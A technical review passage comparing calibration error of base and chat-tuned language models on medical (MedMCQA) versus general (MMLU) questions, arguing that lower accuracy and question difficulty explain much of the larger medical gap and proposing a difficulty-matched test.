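### Asking the base model to judge the reply

Tan and colleagues use the base model as a guide, as the correction methods for lettered questions do. They give it the question and the chat-tuned model's reply, and take the average probability it assigns to the reply's tokens. The table compares the ECE of this measure, in points, with that of two measures that need only the chat-tuned model. The table's averages cover four sets of general questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD).

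| Chat-tuned model | Questions | Average token probability | Stated confidence | Base model's probability for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 17.3 | 17.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of four sets | 38.4 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 34.1 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of four sets | 48.7 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | TriviaQA | 21.2 | 20.5 | 2.7 |
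| OLMo-2-7B | Average of four sets | 36.6 | 23.9 | 15.7 |

On free-response questions, stated confidence was better calibrated than the average token probability in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' early result. On MMLU, where the answer is a letter, stated confidence was better for Qwen and OLMo, but for Llama its calibration error was almost twice as large (20.1 points against 10.7). The format of the answer seems to explain part of the disagreement with the medical studies. A letter's probability measures the model's choice directly, while the average token probability of a sentence measures it poorly, so it is easier for stated confidence to do better on free-response questions.

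The base model's figures were the best of the three almost everywhere, but they were good only on TriviaQA. On the other three sets, the errors ranged from 16 to 32 points. Part of the remaining error may come from having the base model judge a chat-tuned model's answers, since a base model can be well calibrated on its own answers but not on another model's.

Running a second model for every reply takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a simple linear map from the chat-tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities. Across all the tests, including MMLU, this lowered ECE by 35% on average compared with the best alternative that needs no answer key, while running the full base model lowered it by 43%. Much of the base model's output for a reply can apparently still be recovered from the chat-tuned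 model's state.

### Medical questions without options

All the free-response evidence described here on base and chat-tuned pairs comes from general knowledge and mathematics questions. Nakkiran and colleagues used two sets of each, and Tan and colleagues used four sets of general questions. Their only medical material was the medical part of MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and they did not report its results separately. Neither group tested pairs on BioASQ, a set of expert-written biomedical questions, or on MedQA with the options removed, though other researchers may have. In law, Dahl and colleagues asked free-response questions about court cases, but they tested only chat-tuned models.

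The theory suggests that a base model should be able to predict its own answers to trivia-like medical questions, such as which enzyme is missing in a certain disease. Long case histories that require several steps of reasoning are closer to the mathematics problems on which base models became underconfident. The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on common misconceptions, of which there are many about health.

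Anyone designing a medical test would have to decide how finely to group the answers. Suppose 25 of 50 replies say pneumonia, 15 say bacterial pneumonia and 10 name something else. The confidence is 0.80 if the first two count as the same answer and 0.50 otherwise. A clinician might reasonably choose either, depending on whether the distinction changes the treatment. Many exam questions also ask which of the listed drugs or tests is best, and these have no single right answer without the list.

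## Does the subject or its difficulty explain the larger medical gap?

Chat-tuned models tend to have larger calibration errors on medical entrance questions than on a general test. Luo and colleagues tested Dual-Align on MMLU and MedMCQA with the same settings. Before correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three chat-tuned models was about 1.6 times as large on MedMCQA, the medical set, as on MMLU.

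| Chat-tuned model | ECE on MMLU, in points | ECE on MedMCQA, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 26.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 37.1 |

(Another table in the same paper gives the Qwen model 23.8 points on MMLU, but that row repeats Gemma's values and is probably a copying error.)

The DACA paper allows the same comparison for three more chat-tuned models. ECE rises from 12.9 points on MMLU to 19.8 on the medical set for Llama-3-70B, from 20.2 to 26.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 20.0 to 25.2 for Tulu 3. So all six models are worse calibrated on the medical set. The true difference between medical and other questions is probably a little larger, because MMLU includes some medical questions.

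These errors are for the chat-tuned models. The Dual-Align paper reports none for the base models. If the base models' errors on MedMCQA matched those of smaller or older models from the same families in the DACA tests (9.45, 6.99 and 4.42 points), the medical gaps would be 7.5, 19.9 and 32.7 points.

On MMLU, a gap can't be larger than the chat-tuned model's error. On these assumptions, Gemma's gap would be at least 9 points larger in medicine than on MMLU, and Qwen's at least 3 points larger. Llama's gap could be larger in medicine or on MMLU. If its base model had an error of 3 points on MMLU, its gap there would be 7.8 points, almost the same as its medical gap.

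### How lower accuracy raises calibration error

A larger gap in medicine need not mean that chat tuning does something special to medical questions. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence $\bar c$ minus its accuracy $a$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \bar c - a$$

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on every question. If it answers 80% of general questions and 65% of medical questions correctly, its ECE is 0.15 on the general questions and 0.30 on the medical ones. The error doubles because the model is less accurate on the medical questions, even though its confidence is the same.

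*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can also produce a misleadingly low ECE on an easy test.

The identity fails if a model is underconfident in some bins, because ECE ignores the direction of each error, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options per question. The prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis, a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for stated confidence in the post-trained Qwen3 series. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model was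 overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 66.3 | 91.1 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 49.9 | 89.8 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 37.0 | 89.9 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 32.0 | 90.7 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 26.6 | 89.8 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 22.8 | 92.5 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 45 points and ECE falls by 44. The models' average stated confidence was apparently about 90% whether they answered a quarter or two thirds of the questions correctly, so nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from better answers. The smallest model's figures are less reliable than the others because the researchers excluded up to 5,000 of its replies as unusable.

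Accuracy explains much less when the models come from different developers. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally accurate in these tests (77.4% and 78.5%), but their stated confidence had errors of 8.1 and 17.7 points. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration also tended to improve together in logic, but that Gemini 3 was an exception. It had the second-best results but an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2.

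These exceptions show that models differ in their usual level of confidence. The comparison between MMLU and MedMCQA uses the same model, so a change in accuracy is a more plausible explanation for the gap there.

### Estimating the accuracies

The Dual-Align paper gives no accuracies, but its Brier scores allow an estimate of Gemma's accuracy. The scores evidently add up the squared errors over all four options, instead of counting only the chosen one. If a model gives one letter a probability of almost 1, a right answer scores about 0 and a wrong answer scores about 2, because the chosen and correct letters are each off by about 1. Half the model's Brier score and its ECE are then both about equal to its share of wrong answers.

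Gemma's figures fit this closely.

| Question set | Half the Brier score | ECE | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.1% | 23.8% | about 76% |
| MedMCQA | 37.4% | 37.1% | about 63% |

Gemma's confidence seems to have been close to 100% for almost every answer on both sets. Its implied accuracy falls by about 13 points and its ECE rises by about 13, so lower accuracy can account for the whole increase in ECE.

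For Qwen, half the Brier score is 2.7 points above the ECE on MMLU and 4.2 points above it on MedMCQA, so the model was not always completely certain. As a simplification, we can assume that Qwen had the same confidence on every question in a set and split the remaining probability evenly among the other three letters. Accuracies of about 80% on MMLU and 66% on MedMCQA, with confidences of 0.96 and 0.93, would then reproduce the published ECE and Brier score for each set. On that estimate, Qwen's confidence was 3 or 4 points lower on MedMCQA than on MMLU, but its accuracy was about 14 points lower, which accounts for the 10-point rise in ECE.

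Llama's confidence appears to vary too much between questions for this method to work. Qwen's confidence also varies, which makes the Qwen estimate rough and could shift both accuracies by several points.

Independent evidence also indicates that MedMCQA is harder. In separate tests by OpenAI and by Nori and colleagues, GPT-4's base model scored almost 13 points lower on MedMCQA than on MMLU, a gap close to the estimates for Gemma and Qwen.

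The same reasoning may explain why Gemma-3-27B was so much worse calibrated on MedMCQA in the Dual-Align tests than in the DACA tests. DACA reports an ECE of 28.9 points and a Brier score of 0.303, counting only the chosen answer. For a nearly certain model, both figures approximate the share of wrong answers, which would be roughly 30% in the DACA tests and 37% in the Dual-Align tests. Most of the 8-point difference could come from Gemma giving more wrong answers in the Dual-Align tests, with little change in its confidence.

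### What remains after temperature scaling

Luo and colleagues also used the answer key to fit a temperature to each question set. The table shows the calibration error and Brier score after this correction.

| Chat-tuned model | ECE on MMLU, in points | ECE on MedMCQA, in points | Brier score on MMLU | Brier score on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.441 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.326 | 0.498 |
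| Gemma-3-27B | 5.2 | 6.9 | 0.359 | 0.519 |

The medical errors were 6, 10 and 13 points larger than the general ones before the correction, and only 0.1, 1.3 and 1.7 points larger after it. Some of the remaining gap is small-sample error, because the medical test had fewer questions. The temperatures removed between 78% and 86% of the error on MMLU and 81% to 91% on MedMCQA. A single temperature for each question set can therefore correct most of whatever makes the medical errors larger.

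This counts against a medical effect that varies by topic. If chat tuning had made models overconfident about drugs but left their confidence about anatomy unchanged, a single temperature for all of MedMCQA would have improved calibration on drugs and worsened it on anatomy. That would have left a large error, unless the errors on the two topics happened to cancel within the bins.

There may still be a stronger uniform effect in medicine. The researchers fitted a separate temperature to each set of questions, so the medical set may have needed a much higher one. They do not report the temperatures.

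The Brier scores are more informative about difficulty. Once the correction has removed most of the calibration error, a higher score mainly means that the model gets more questions wrong or is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 would score 0.75. All three models score worse on MedMCQA after the correction, so the medical questions were harder for them. Llama's score rises by 0.07, while Qwen's and Gemma's rise by 0.17 and 0.16. Llama also had the smallest increase in ECE before the correction, which fits the accuracy explanation.

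### Medicine compared with mathematics

If medicine itself worsened calibration, chat-tuned models should be worse calibrated on it than on other difficult subjects. SupportCal, by a separate group, tested six of the same chat-tuned models on MedMCQA and on MathQA's word problems. The table gives uncorrected ECE in points.

| Chat-tuned model | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 38.0 | 37.0 |
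| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 33.7 | 37.3 |
| Mean of the six | 29.2 | 28.6 |

Four models have a higher error in medicine than in mathematics, two have a higher error in mathematics, and the mean errors are almost equal. Three of those four are Qwen models that probably received similar post-training, so their results are not independent evidence that error is higher in medicine.

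Even the Qwen results may depend on the protocol. For the same three models, the DACA paper reports MathQA errors 7 to 8 points higher than the ones here, which is more than the 3 to 5 points by which the medical errors exceed the mathematics errors. In the DACA tests, the larger Qwen2.5-72B had a higher error on MathQA (30.7 points) than on MedMCQA (21.8 points), the reverse of the order here.

Post-training also changed more answers in mathematics than in medicine. In the SupportCal tests, which covered a wider group of models, chat-tuned models and their base models chose different letters on a median of 46.7% of MathQA questions and 28.9% of MedMCQA questions. If disagreement is a rough sign of how much tuning altered a model's behaviour in a subject, tuning had less effect in medicine.

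Mathematics is an imperfect baseline because a model that must reply with a letter cannot write out its calculations first. But the results show that large calibration errors also occur outside medicine.

### Other results by subject

Breaking test results down by subject could show whether law and finance resemble medicine. Tao and colleagues do this for MMLU-Pro, but only for AUROC, which measures ranking rather than calibration. For this analysis, they had another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, convert the wording of each reply, such as "probably" or "might", into a numerical confidence score.

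The models' average AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Tao and colleagues found this pattern with both stated confidence and token probabilities. They call the first group reasoning subjects and the second knowledge subjects, and suggest that structured problems help models judge their own answers. Health doesn't fit well in the reasoning group, since many medical exam questions mainly test recall. Business, the category closest to finance, is in neither group.

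This puts health and law on opposite sides, which suggests that a user could rely more on a model's low confidence in a medical answer than in a legal one. It doesn't show that models are better calibrated in health, because Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC across the 80 models when they measured confidence from wording. Accuracy could also explain part of the difference between subjects, since Plaut and colleagues found that more accurate models usually have a higher AUROC.

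Smaller studies don't show a consistent pattern by profession either. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) describes a model trained to mark each answer as confident or unsure. Jurisprudence and high-school microeconomics were among the MMLU subjects most often associated with confident wrong answers, but international law was among those most often associated with confident right ones. In medicine, the model tended to answer wrongly but correctly mark its answers as unsure. He and colleagues, however, found that Llama-2-Chat 70B was much better calibrated on Jurisprudence than on Professional Law, so a subject's rank in one model is a poor guide to its rank in another.

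Models can also be less well calibrated on specialised questions outside the professions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) compares the stated confidence of 12 models on general questions and on questions specific to one language. Calibration was significantly worse on the language-specific questions. Lower accuracy alone could produce that result, as it could in medicine.

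Tao and colleagues also compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models. Contrary to most other results, the post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size tested, with all three measures of confidence. The prompt may be responsible, because it required an explanation, a letter and a confidence figure in a fixed format, a task that instruction tuning teaches directly. The token-probability measure also covered the whole reply, so it included the model's uncertainty about how to word its explanation. The comparison doesn't hold accuracy constant, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better answers. Still, the result suggests that the size and even the sign of a subject's calibration gap may depend on how researchers ask for the answer.

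### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Subtracting the base model's error does not remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose that a base model is perfectly calibrated and gives its favourite option a probability $t$, with the rest split evenly among three others. If chat tuning doubles all its scores, its confidence becomes

$$c = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + (1-t)^2/3}$$

The base model's ECE is zero, so the calibration gap is $c - t$.

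| True chance that the favourite is right | Confidence after tuning | Calibration gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.980 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.942 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.871 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.571 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.355 | 6 |

Tuning changes the scores in exactly the same way in every row, but the gap ranges from 6 to 27 points. The gap is largest on moderately hard questions. It shrinks on very hard ones because the model's scores for the answer letters are nearly equal, which leaves little difference for tuning to exaggerate.

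Two question sets can have the same average accuracy and very different gaps. If every question in one set has a true chance of 0.6 of being answered correctly, the accuracy is 60% and the gap is 27 points. If half the questions in another set have a chance of 0.9 and half have a chance of 0.3, the accuracy is again 60%, but the gap is only about 8 points. A researcher who matched medical and general questions on average accuracy alone could therefore mistake a difference in gap caused by the spread of difficulty for an effect of the subject.

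### A comparison that could settle the question

A better test would match questions by how certain the base model is about each one:

1. Give a base model and its chat-tuned version the same medical and general questions, in the same format, after removing the medical subjects from the general set.
2. Sort the questions into narrow bands by the base model's confidence, and weight the general questions so that each band counts as much as it does in the medical set.
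3. Check that the base model's accuracy within each band is about the same for both sets.
4. Subtract the general calibration gap from the medical one.

The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{base}})_{\text{medical}} - (\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{base}})_{\text{general}}$$

If Δ were close to zero after matching, difficulty would be enough to explain the larger medical gap. A clearly positive value would suggest that something about medical questions or the post-training data contributes to the gap. The third step matters because a base model could already be poorly calibrated in medicine. At the same confidence, it might be right on 70% of general questions but only 60% of medical ones.

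ECE also hardly changes once confidence is close to 1. In the example above, doubling the scores on questions with a true chance of 0.8 produces a gap of 18.0 points, and tripling them produces a gap of 19.8. If tuning tripled the scores in medicine and only doubled them elsewhere, the gaps would be nearly the same.

The temperature that restores calibration would show the difference clearly, because it would be 3 in medicine and 2 elsewhere. In the table above, it would be 2 in every row, however hard the questions. A researcher could fit separate temperatures to the base and chat-tuned models in each subject, then divide the chat-tuned model's temperature by the base model's. The ratio estimates how much tuning sharpened the scores in that subject, after accounting for any miscalibration of the base model. It is less exact when tuning has changed many of the answers, because the new scores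 are then not just a scaled-up version of the old ones.

The sharpening seems to vary. The temperatures that He et al. estimated for Llama-2-Chat 70B differed almost threefold between tasks, although Kadavath et al. found that a single temperature worked on three evaluations. He et al. didn't estimate a separate temperature for medicine.

Researchers also have most of the tools for this. *Thermometer* produces one temperature per subject by averaging its predictions for the individual questions. The DACA paper fitted a temperature to each of MMLU's 57 subjects but doesn't report them. They would be imprecise anyway, because each subject has so few validation questions.

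The larger question sets, with about 2,900 MedMCQA questions and 8,000 general ones, would be adequate. They would give Δ a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, assuming that both models are overconfident throughout and that exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. Weighting the general questions would widen the margin somewhat. All the base and chat-tuned models in the Dual-Align tests have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run the comparison.
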